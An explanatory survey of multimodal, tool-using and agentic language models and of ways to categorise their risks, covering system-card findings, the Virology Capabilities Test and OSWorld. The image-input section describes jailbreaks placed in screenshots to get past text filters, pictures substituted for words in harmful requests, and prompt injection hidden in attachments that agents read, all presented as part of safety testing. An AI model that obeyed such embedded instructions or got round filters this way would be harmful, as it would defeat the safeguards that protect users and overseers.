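# Language models with images, tools and loops: what they can do and how to categorise their risks

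## Background: language models, tools and categories of risk

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by estimating which words are likely to follow a given passage. Its developers train it to do this on enormous quantities of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known products of this technology, but many current products also take in pictures and sound, search the web, run programs and work through long tasks with little supervision. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several schemes for categorising their risks. These schemes often disagree, partly because some classify the trained program, some the product around it, and some the harm that might follow.

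### Predicting the next token

A token is the unit a language model processes. It can be a word, part of a word or, in newer models, a piece of an image or sound in the same numerical form. Given a list of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Introduction* (2026) gives the example "The cat sat on the", where the next token is "mat" with probability 0.41, "floor" with 0.19 and "sofa" with 0.11, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.29. To write a sentence, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

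The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, explains the training with a nursery rhyme in *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*. The model receives "Mary" and assigns probabilities to possible next words. The training software compares these with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) to make "had" more likely. Then the model receives "Mary had", and so on through the text. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains each next word.

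A language model can answer questions and write programs by predicting how a text continues. A good continuation of "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named" gives her name, and a good continuation of text that announces a Python function for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a working program. But a model that has had only this first stage of training is awkward to use, and would probably produce nothing useful if the request for that function began with "Please write". Developers therefore train it further, on worked examples and with rewards for outputs that people prefer, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps most in mathematics, coding and science.

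Strictly speaking, the trained network does not produce text at all. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe its core as a function $p_\theta$ that takes a list of tokens and returns a score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, usually with the formula

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

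where $T$ is a setting called temperature, and then picks a token. If the probabilities for the cat sentence come from $T = 1$, "mat" is about 2.2 times as likely as "floor". At $T = 0.5$ it is about 4.7 times as likely, with exactly the same parameters. So even a plain chatbot's behaviour depends partly on something outside the trained network, and this matters more as developers add more software.

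### Modalities, tools and loops

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video. Adding one means converting the new kind of data into tokens that the network can process alongside words. Given a photograph of a receipt and a question about the total, the model still works by predicting the text of an answer.

A tool is software or a device that the model can call, such as web search, a code interpreter or a mailbox. To use one, the model outputs a command in an agreed format. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, recognises the command, carries it out and adds the results to the model's input.

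If the scaffold keeps doing this, so that each result shapes the next command, the system has a loop. An agent is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses actions, receives their results and continues towards a goal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats a general-purpose model inside such scaffolding as the leading way to build agents today in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*.

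Loops worked badly at first. In March 2024 CSET wrote, in *Multimodality, Tool Use, and Autonomous Agents*, that agents had "largely not been reliable enough to deploy in real-life use cases". One problem was that errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and a single error ruins the task, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability, or some ability to recover from mistakes, makes much longer tasks feasible.

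In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. That figure is already out of date, because agents in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These agents work alone or in large teams. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

### Model and system

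A model is a trained network, consisting of its architecture and learned parameters. A system is a model plus everything needed to use it, such as an interface, instructions, tools, memory and filters. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content checks.

The difference matters for safety because the added parts can change what the system can do. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research in November 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues describe a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks. Adding the manual for some attack software to its standing instructions may give the system that ability without further training. They conclude that auditors should examine systems, and that a change to those instructions could be enough to justify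 a new audit.

What counts as part of the model is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function and treat everything else as test conditions, though they allow that software which stays fixed across all tests might as well count as part of the model. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments through which developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, uses the term more loosely. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, "model" can cover versions with access to different tools. A test result for "the model" might therefore describe a network alone or a network with a web browser, so readers have to check which was tested.

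### Capability, propensity and affordance

A capability is what a model or system can do when it tries. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because their account does not require a model to have intentions. To test whether a model can add two-digit numbers, for example, a tester supplies pairs of numbers and checks the sums. A wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the capability, because the prompt may have been badly worded. Testers therefore put effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do.

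A propensity is what a model tends to do. GPT-3.5 could write discriminatory text, as users showed by getting around its safeguards, but it usually declined when asked directly. An affordance is what a model's surroundings let it do, for example through the tools and permissions it has. A system may have the capability to browse the web but be unable to do so because it has no internet connection.

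Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do in any surroundings. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances for itself. They suggest that GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with a web browser it could find an online calculator and get the sum right. Addition is then a reachable capability, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. This is a good reason to review new permissions as carefully as new models, as they recommend.

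Capability and propensity also need different kinds of measurement. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) start from a standard formula in educational testing for the probability of success, $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$. Here $\theta$ is ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, $a$ sets how sharply the probability rises with ability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Under this formula, more ability never lowers the probability of success. Too much or too little of a propensity can lower it, so they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit. After some rescaling, the product is highest in an ideal band between the two limits.

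Their example is a system that likes red and must choose the pot with more money in it. A slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly if the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, but it takes a strong preference if the blue pot holds $200. The researchers pushed six families of language models towards one end or the other of several such scales. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The scales covered fairly harmless traits (colour preference, risk aversion, extraversion, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge), so it is unclear how well the method would work for something like deception, which a model might hide.

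Capabilities and affordances are harder to separate in practice. The Code of Practice lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance. This is consistent, but a single web browser then falls under both categories, since knowing how to operate it is a capability and having it is an affordance.

### What a risk category is for

Risk is usually defined as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A risk category groups systems or events that people want to treat alike, and much of its value comes from the decisions people base on it.

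How a developer categorises a product can affect how it tests it. The Code of Practice requires developers to test a model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those they expect in use, so testers have more reason to set up a mailbox for a product categorised as an "agent" than for one categorised as a "chatbot". The deadline for reporting an incident also depends on its category. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

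Categories also let people compare incidents. To tell whether a type of accident is becoming more common, different organisations need to record it under the same heading. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on how often AI causes harm, and how badly, remain limited for most risks. Finally, categories help people communicate if everyone uses the terms in the same way, which is not the case for "systemic risk". Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from how AI changes society, such as disruption of the labour market, while the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

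Risks can be classified in at least six ways: by harm, tool, capability, autonomy, training compute or intended use. Classification by harm is the most familiar. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) groups harms under six headings for lawmakers, including bias in automated decisions, security threats and psychological harms, whereas Bengio and colleagues use three (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks). Such lists help a legislature decide what to prevent, but they are less useful to an engineer with a new product, because almost any general-purpose system could contribute to almost any harm.

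Risks can be sorted by the tools the developer has connected to the model. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a 2025 framework for governing agents, uses capabilities instead, because one tool may allow several quite different actions, such as reading colleagues' code and changing it. The framework also rests on the claim that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. This seems too simple, since an agent with ten capabilities and access to nothing important could well be safer than one with a single capability and the company's bank login. There is also no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities. Autonomy, or how far a system proceeds without a person's approval, is separate from both tools and capabilities.

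An advantage of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is that a developer can count it before running any tests. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. But in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the duties.

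Categorising risks by intended use takes the setting into account. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that the same skill at sorting records has different implications in a hospital than in a film recommendation service. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, objects that rules based on use can burden developers as heavily as rules aimed at models, because compliance costs deter customers. It also criticises rules aimed at models, because a growing share of a system's abilities and risks comes from the scaffolding and the computing power used to run it.

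An AI office assistant that a company provides to its staff illustrates these choices. An employee types a request and can add screenshots or attachments, which the assistant reads along with the text. The assistant can search the web, read the employee's mailbox and send email from the employee's address. It can also write code and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the code can affect outside it. After each action, the scaffold returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action.

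Suppose the employee asks it to sort out a disputed invoice. The assistant finds the email thread, reads the amounts from a scanned attachment, looks up the supplier's published rates, runs a short program to recalculate the total and sends a reply. The company decides how much of the mailbox the assistant can open, and whether a person must approve each message before it goes out.

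## Image and sound input: GPT-4 with vision and its successors

OpenAI made image input widely available in September 2023 with GPT-4 with vision (GPT-4V), and published a system card describing how it had tested the model and what it found. In August 2024 it published a system card for GPT-4o, which also takes in and produces speech. Both models are now old, but the two cards are a useful record of the hazards people expected from images and voice, and of how well the early safeguards worked.

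### From pixels to tokens

The standard way of preparing an image comes from research on image recognition. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to classify pictures by treating small squares of each picture as if they were words.

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 14 rows of 14 patches. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, with patches of side $P$, the number of patches is

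$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196$$

Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so one patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies this list, $x_i$, by a matrix $E$ to get a vector, meaning a list of numbers of a fixed length. It then adds another vector, $p_i$, that depends only on where the patch was in the image:

$$z_i = x_i E + p_i$$

Training sets the values of $E$ and $p_i$. Without $p_i$, the network could not tell the image from a version with its patches shuffled.

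The 196 vectors then pass through the transformer's layers. Each layer updates every vector using all the others, so the vector for a patch that shows half a digit comes to carry information about the other half in the next patch. Treating every pixel as a token would be simpler but far too slow. The image has 50,176 pixels, so each layer would have to compare about 2.5 billion pairs, instead of about 38,000 for 196 patches.

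Fine detail takes a lot of computation for the same reason. If software shrinks a scanned A4 invoice to 224 pixels high, each pixel covers about 1.3 millimetres of paper and the small print becomes unreadable. A scan at 150 dots per inch would keep the small print readable, but it would produce about 8,500 patches of the same size.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues' network could only output a label for the whole picture. A system that answers questions about an image has to pass the vectors to a language model. The language model has a table with one vector for each text token, but no entries for image patches. Developers therefore add a small trained layer that converts each vector from the image network (the image encoder) into the form the language model uses for words. The 196 converted vectors go into the input next to the tokens of the user's question, and the model processes them together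 and predicts its answer as usual.

The converted vectors don't correspond to particular words, so a safety filter that searches the input for forbidden phrases finds none in a picture.

### Attached encoders, joint training and audio

A cruder method is to have another program describe the image in words and give the description to the language model. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Multimodal Agents* that early systems often did this with both images and audio. The descriptions tended to contain a lot of irrelevant material, especially for video, and the language models of the time could take in only short inputs.

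Attaching an image encoder to a language model avoids the need to describe the image in text first. The developer can take an existing model and an existing encoder and train mainly the layer between them, which takes relatively little compute. But the language model receives only the information the encoder preserves, and an encoder that learned to distinguish dogs from cats may well lose the lettering on a collar.

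The alternative is to train one network on several modalities from the start. This costs more, but all its parameters can adapt to every kind of input, and the same network can learn to produce images or sound. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model of this type, in which a single network processes all inputs and outputs. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4V's design. The model was first trained to predict the next word, using a large collection of text and images.

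Audio works in much the same way. Software cuts a recording into short stretches and an encoder turns each stretch into a vector. If each vector covered 40 milliseconds, a minute of speech would take 1,500 tokens, whereas a transcript might take about 200. The extra tokens can carry tone, accent and background noise, which a transcript leaves out. To reply in speech, a jointly trained model predicts audio tokens and a decoder converts them into sound.

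Many earlier voice assistants used one program to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write a reply, and another program to read it aloud. GPT-4o did all this with one network and answered in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. Because the model receives the audio itself rather than only a transcript, it can also draw conclusions about who is speaking, or copy their voice.

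### What images added to the hazards of text

Many of the new hazards in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) concern people in photographs. OpenAI tested whether the model would identify celebrities, members of Congress and private individuals, using pictures of employees for the last group. It then trained the model to refuse such requests. The final version refused more than 98% of them, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%. This drop reflects a change in the model's propensity to answer, and the model may still have been able to identify people if a user got around the refusals.

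Refusing to describe faces also denied blind users information that sighted people get by looking. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, tried the model with nearly 200 testers at first and 16,000 by September 2023. Many wanted to know what the people around them looked like. OpenAI decided to work towards letting the product describe faces without naming anyone.

Another hazard was what OpenAI calls ungrounded inference, which means drawing a conclusion that the picture can't support. For example, a user might ask what job a woman in a photograph has, or which of several people is most dangerous. When testers asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture, it talked about her body weight. After further training, the model refused all such requests in OpenAI's tests.

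OpenAI also checked whether the model could work out where someone had taken a photograph. It usually got no closer than the city, which limited its use for tracking someone down. This result is three years old and does not show how precisely a current model can place a photograph. The model could also solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, which raised the concern that AI systems could use services intended for people.

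GPT-4V's main problem with medical and scientific images was error. Doctors who tested it found that it could interpret the same scan correctly once and wrongly the next time. It also confused left and right. By convention, the right side of a scan shows the patient's left, so this mistake could lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body. The model misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures, though it occasionally recognised a poisonous mushroom. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical function. Be My Eyes told its users not to rely on it to read prescriptions or cross the street.

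Image input also gave users a new way to deliver jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Users can put a jailbreak in a screenshot, where text filters can't find it. OpenAI converted a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to see whether they worked better that way. It also tested harmful requests in which pictures replaced some of the words, such as a knife for "kill". It then added software that reads any text in an image and passes it to the ordinary text filter. With this software and the model's own training, the system refused 100% of a set of screenshots, which was OpenAI's target. The model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice, a category for which OpenAI had trained it on prompts that mixed words and pictures.

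OpenAI did not focus these tests on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons because, it said, image input "does not meaningfully alter" the model's capabilities in those areas. This was reasonable for a model that couldn't reliably recognise fentanyl.

### What voice added

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o replied in a voice like the user's, although OpenAI had not intended this. The ability to imitate voices could also help a fraudster impersonate someone. OpenAI restricted the model to a few preset voices made with actors, and added a classifier that checks the audio as it is generated and stops the conversation if the voice changes. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision in English was 0.96, so about one alarm in 25 was false.

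Identifying a speaker by voice is the audio equivalent of identifying a person by face. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices but to answer if the words alone are enough, as with someone reciting "four score and seven years ago". Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers to legitimate requests rose from 70% to 83%. OpenAI also separated questions about a speaker's traits that a recording could plausibly answer, such as accent, from those it couldn't, such as intelligence. The released model handled 84% of these questions as intended, up from 60%.

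Safety training on text mostly carried over to speech. OpenAI converted its written safety tests into audio with a text-to-speech program and found that GPT-4o avoided unsafe output 93% of the time, compared with 95% for text. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech may not represent how people really talk, with different intonation, noise in the room and others talking over them. Testers saw occasional signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the safeguards less reliable.

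Some testers worried that false claims would be more persuasive in an expressive voice. OpenAI ran a study with more than 3,800 people in the United States and found no sign that GPT-4o's voice was more persuasive than a person's. Its audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. OpenAI rated persuasion by voice as low risk and persuasion by text as just over the threshold for medium risk.

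Emotional reliance was harder to measure. A few early users talked to the model as if they had a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these cases harmless in themselves, but it thought a humanlike voice might strengthen such attachments over time and planned to study this further.

### The same hazards in 2025 and 2026

Only a fairly small part of OpenAI's later testing is specific to image input. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responded safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. The GPT-4o card had tied emotional reliance to voice, whereas OpenAI now includes it among its tests for users under 18, where Astra also improved on GPT-5.6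 Sol. OpenAI has trained the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, however they communicate with it.

GPT-4o could produce artificial speech but was poor at recognising it. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that it was worse at detecting machine-generated audio than most of the other models tested. It also recognised fraudulent calls inconsistently, with 100% accuracy on two sets of recordings and 15.79% on a third.

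Models have become much better at interpreting scientific images. In April 2026, biologists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, showed a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study. It interpreted both figures correctly, and more completely than GPT-5.4 had. Performance in chemistry remains uneven. Chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5 for Anthropic in June 2026 found that it could not generate or verify correct molecular notation. Because that notation is text, GPT-4V's trouble with chemical structures may not have been due only to difficulty reading images.

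### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known attempt to measure how much models can help with practical laboratory work. A question typically describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and the organisers removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image.

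SecureBio gave expert virologists questions matched to the areas they knew best, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their own questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already outscored the median expert in February 2024.

Scores have risen further since. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every human expert who had taken the VCT. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model a slightly higher score, and Anthropic reports even higher scores for its Mythos models.

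| Who or what took the test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, on matched questions | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio |
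| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | Anthropic |

Small gaps in this table probably mean little, because the two organisations ran the test separately and may have set it up differently. The human score is low because each answer key records what several virologists agreed on, and individual experts often disagreed with it. SecureBio suggests that the models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists, which brings their answers close to the consensus. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the key, and SecureBio has begun to ask how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer a reliable standard.

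Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were close to the maximum score on two of the three most common public tests in this area, but not on the VCT. Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable if it reaches the human average of 22.1%. This threshold is less informative than the test itself, because every model in the table reaches it easily.

A high score shows that a model can give troubleshooting advice that used to require an experienced colleague. It doesn't directly measure danger, because the test covers standard methods that virologists use every day for beneficial research and leaves out some material that its makers considered too hazardous. It also can't show whether someone with a model's advice would succeed in the lab.

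It's harder to determine how much of this depends on images. The overall score combines text-only and image questions, so it could rise even if a model improved only on the text-only ones. In its work on GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported results for the text-only questions separately from those for the full test. A "VCT score" from the text-only questions would not measure how well a model uses images, and would not be comparable with a score on the full test.

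### Does a new modality create a new category of risk?

When it released GPT-4V, OpenAI wrote that models with image input "expand the risk surface" compared with text-only models. Much of the evidence suggests that images and sound are other routes to familiar harms, although OpenAI's statement could be read to mean that each new modality brings new kinds of risk. Refusals learned from text mostly carried over to speech. Anthropic lists the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) under known biological weapons, next to a test of designing DNA that evades screening, and has no separate category for dangers from images.

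One way to decide between these views is to replace the image or recording with an accurate written description and check whether the hazard remains. It clearly does for a screenshot of a request for bomb-making instructions, since the words are the same and the image only gets them past a text filter. The same applies to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an attachment that an agent reads. Developers need an additional safeguard for such cases, but not a new category of harm.

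A photograph of a failed virology experiment is less clear-cut. An experienced virologist could probably get much the same help by describing it in words, but a beginner who may not know which features matter can send the photograph instead. Image input makes the same harm more likely, because more people can get help that might lead to it. This is a good reason to revisit OpenAI's 2023 judgement, based on what GPT-4V could do, that images made little difference to weapons capabilities. Later models are far better at this kind of work.

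For faces and voices, however, image and sound add new capabilities, even though most existing lists of harms already include the results, such as loss of privacy and fraud. A photograph might identify a stranger when a description such as "a man of about forty with a beard" would not. A transcript doesn't reveal whose voice it was, and a text-only model can't suddenly start speaking in the user's voice.

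The claim is therefore mostly wrong for categories of harm and partly right for categories of capability. Categories of capability are more useful for planning tests. A developer who thinks only about harms could reasonably convert its text tests to speech and check transcripts of the replies, as OpenAI did for much of its work on GPT-4o. This would catch spoken instructions for a crime but miss a harmless sentence spoken in a voice copied without permission, which is why OpenAI needed a classifier that works on the sound itself.

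## Tools and loops: coding agents and computer-use agents

Coding agents mostly work through text commands, while computer-use agents operate ordinary programs with a mouse pointer and keyboard. Both depend on a scaffold to carry out the model's requests and return the results.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

Before a task starts, the scaffold adds a description of each tool to the model's input, including its name, its purpose and the information it needs. A tool for running commands might have the name `run_command` and need only the text of the command. To use it, the model outputs something like this:

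`{"tool": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "python test_total.py"}}`

The scaffold checks that the request has the right format, runs the command and returns the result, including any error message, to the model as tokens. When the model replies without a request, the scaffold shows the reply to the user and the loop ends. Because every action passes through the scaffold, it is a natural place for limits, such as a rule that blocks any command that deletes files.

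Suppose an employee asks the office assistant why a script that adds up invoices returns too low a total. The script comes with a test on three invoices, for 300.00, 1,200.00 and 49,90. The last is from a German supplier, who uses a comma as the decimal point, so the correct total is 1,549.90.

The assistant's first request reads the script, which skips any amount it can't convert to a number. The second request runs the test, and the script gives a total of 300.00. The model writes that the commas are probably the cause, and its third request edits the script to delete commas before converting the amounts. The fourth request runs the test again, and the total is now 6,490.00 because the edit has turned 49,90 into 4,990. The assistant uses its fifth request to print the three invoices and finds the German amount. The sixth request changes the script to treat a comma as a decimal point if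 exactly two digits follow it at the end of the amount, then reruns the test. The test passes, and the assistant explains the problem to the employee.

The assistant repaired its mistake only because the test exposed it. If the test had included only the first two invoices, the third request would have produced the expected total of 1,500.00, and the employee would have received a script that records German invoices at 100 times their value. Without outside information such as a test result, a second look can make an answer worse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that prompting models to reconsider their answers can spoil correct ones.

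The model remembers earlier turns only because the scaffold includes them in the input each time. On a long task, this record eventually exceeds the context window, the largest input the model can take. Scaffolds have usually had the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, each compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed. OpenAI's coding scaffold, Codex, now has an experimental alternative in which the model keeps notes and can search the earlier record.

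### ReAct and AutoGPT

The assistant's remark about commas was reasoning written between two actions. *ReAct* (2022) introduced this pattern as a way of prompting language models. Earlier methods had a model either reason in text or choose actions, but not both. If $A$ is the set of actions available to an agent and $L$ is the set of all possible texts, an agent using ReAct chooses from $A \cup L$. A written thought therefore counts as an action. It changes nothing outside the model, but it becomes part of the input for the next step. To show the model the format, the prompt included a few worked examples in which people had written their thoughts alongside their actions.

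*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the idea that ReAct got good results because written reasoning helped models to plan. In its experiments, which included a text game about household chores, success depended mainly on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task. Changes as small as replacing words with synonyms could lower performance. If this is right, ReAct's early scores are weak evidence that the reasoning helped. But developers now train models to use tools, so the models depend much less on examples in the prompt. The loop is still in use, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists ReAct among its scaffolds in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

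AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released as free software in March 2023, brought such loops to wide public attention. The user gave it a goal, and GPT-4 divided the goal into smaller tasks and worked through them using web search and files. It often repeated itself or lost track of the goal, but it showed that turning a chat model into an agent takes little extra software.

### Computer use and OSWorld

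A computer-use agent operates programs through their windows and buttons, so it can use the many programs that have no text commands that an agent could use. It needs both image input and tools. The scaffold gives the model a screenshot, and the model outputs an action such as `click(300, 540)`, where the numbers are a screen position in pixels. The scaffold performs the click, takes a new screenshot and runs the model again. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 8,100 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the model may have to find one small button among them.

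*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this ability. It describes each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information. At step $t$, the computer is in a state $s_t$, which includes all its files and open windows. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a screenshot, which leaves out some of the state. For example, a screenshot of a browser doesn't show the unsaved document behind it. The agent then chooses an action $a_t$, which produces a new state $s_{t+1}$ and observation $o_{t+1}$. At the end, a reward function gives a score from 0 to 1.

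OSWorld has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, in programs for browsing, email, spreadsheets and image editing, among others. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset, and starts partway through some work. A script then checks the final state. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks whether they are gone from the browser's data, so any method of deleting them counts. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to say so.

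Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, typically in just under two minutes each. The best agent of early 2024, GPT-4 using only a text list of the items on the screen, completed 12.24%. The best agent that used only screenshots completed 5.80%. Agents clicked in the wrong place, repeated actions that had not worked and got stuck when an unexpected window opened.

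Agents now exceed the students' score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results, listed the best agent at 90.2% in August 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% using only screenshots. This is a modest achievement because the tasks are very short and the students were newcomers. Claude Fable 5 was also allowed 100 steps per task, compared with 15 for the agents of 2024.

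*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim on an old-fashioned website. It has to follow a PDF guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and look up an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by another program.

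The test gives each agent a partial score, based on an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, and a strict score, which counts only tasks completed in full. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best strict score, 20.6%, with a partial score of 54.8%. Agents could operate the programs well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. On the longest tasks, strict scores fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high.

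Later models score higher. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that don't need internet access. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7%, though Anthropic modified some of the tasks and grading for that run.

| Test | Who or what took it | Tasks completed | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
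| OSWorld | Computer science students | 72.4% | – | Xie and colleagues |
| OSWorld | GPT-4, from a text list (2024) | 12.2% | – | Xie and colleagues |
| OSWorld | Gemini Pro Vision, from screenshots (2024) | 5.8% | – | Xie and colleagues |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | – | Yutori |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI |
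| OSWorld 2.0, modified | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |

The strict score matters more for most users. An expense claim with the right amount and receipts but the wrong employee number would get plenty of partial credit, even though the employee would not be reimbursed.

### Why long tasks were hard

If one error ruins a task, as in the earlier 20-step example, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$, where $p$ is the chance of success at each step. Even with 99% success per step, 100 steps succeed only 37% of the time:

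$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Now suppose that the agent notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors. A step leaves a lasting error only if something goes wrong and the repair fails, which has probability $(1-p)(1-r)$. The whole task then succeeds with probability

$$\left[1 - (1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

If the agent repairs 90% of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps with no unrepaired error is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. An agent that repaired none would need to get 99.9% of its steps right to do as well.

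This helps to explain why agents improved so much while remaining far from perfect at each step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the progress mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at reasoning, using tools and adapting to mistakes. Much of the improvement in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well when software can check the answer. The invoice test, for example, could provide the reward in training as well as reveal mistakes during the task.

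The calculation assumes that steps are equally hard and independent, so that an error at one step doesn't make later errors more likely. Neither assumption is quite true. In experiments described in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that answered without written reasoning. When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, it stayed fairly accurate up to turn 100.

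Errors also cluster in particular tasks. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success on every run, only about 3% of tasks would show six successes or six failures. So GPT-5's results depended mainly on the task rather than on luck, and retrying a failed task would often have made no difference.

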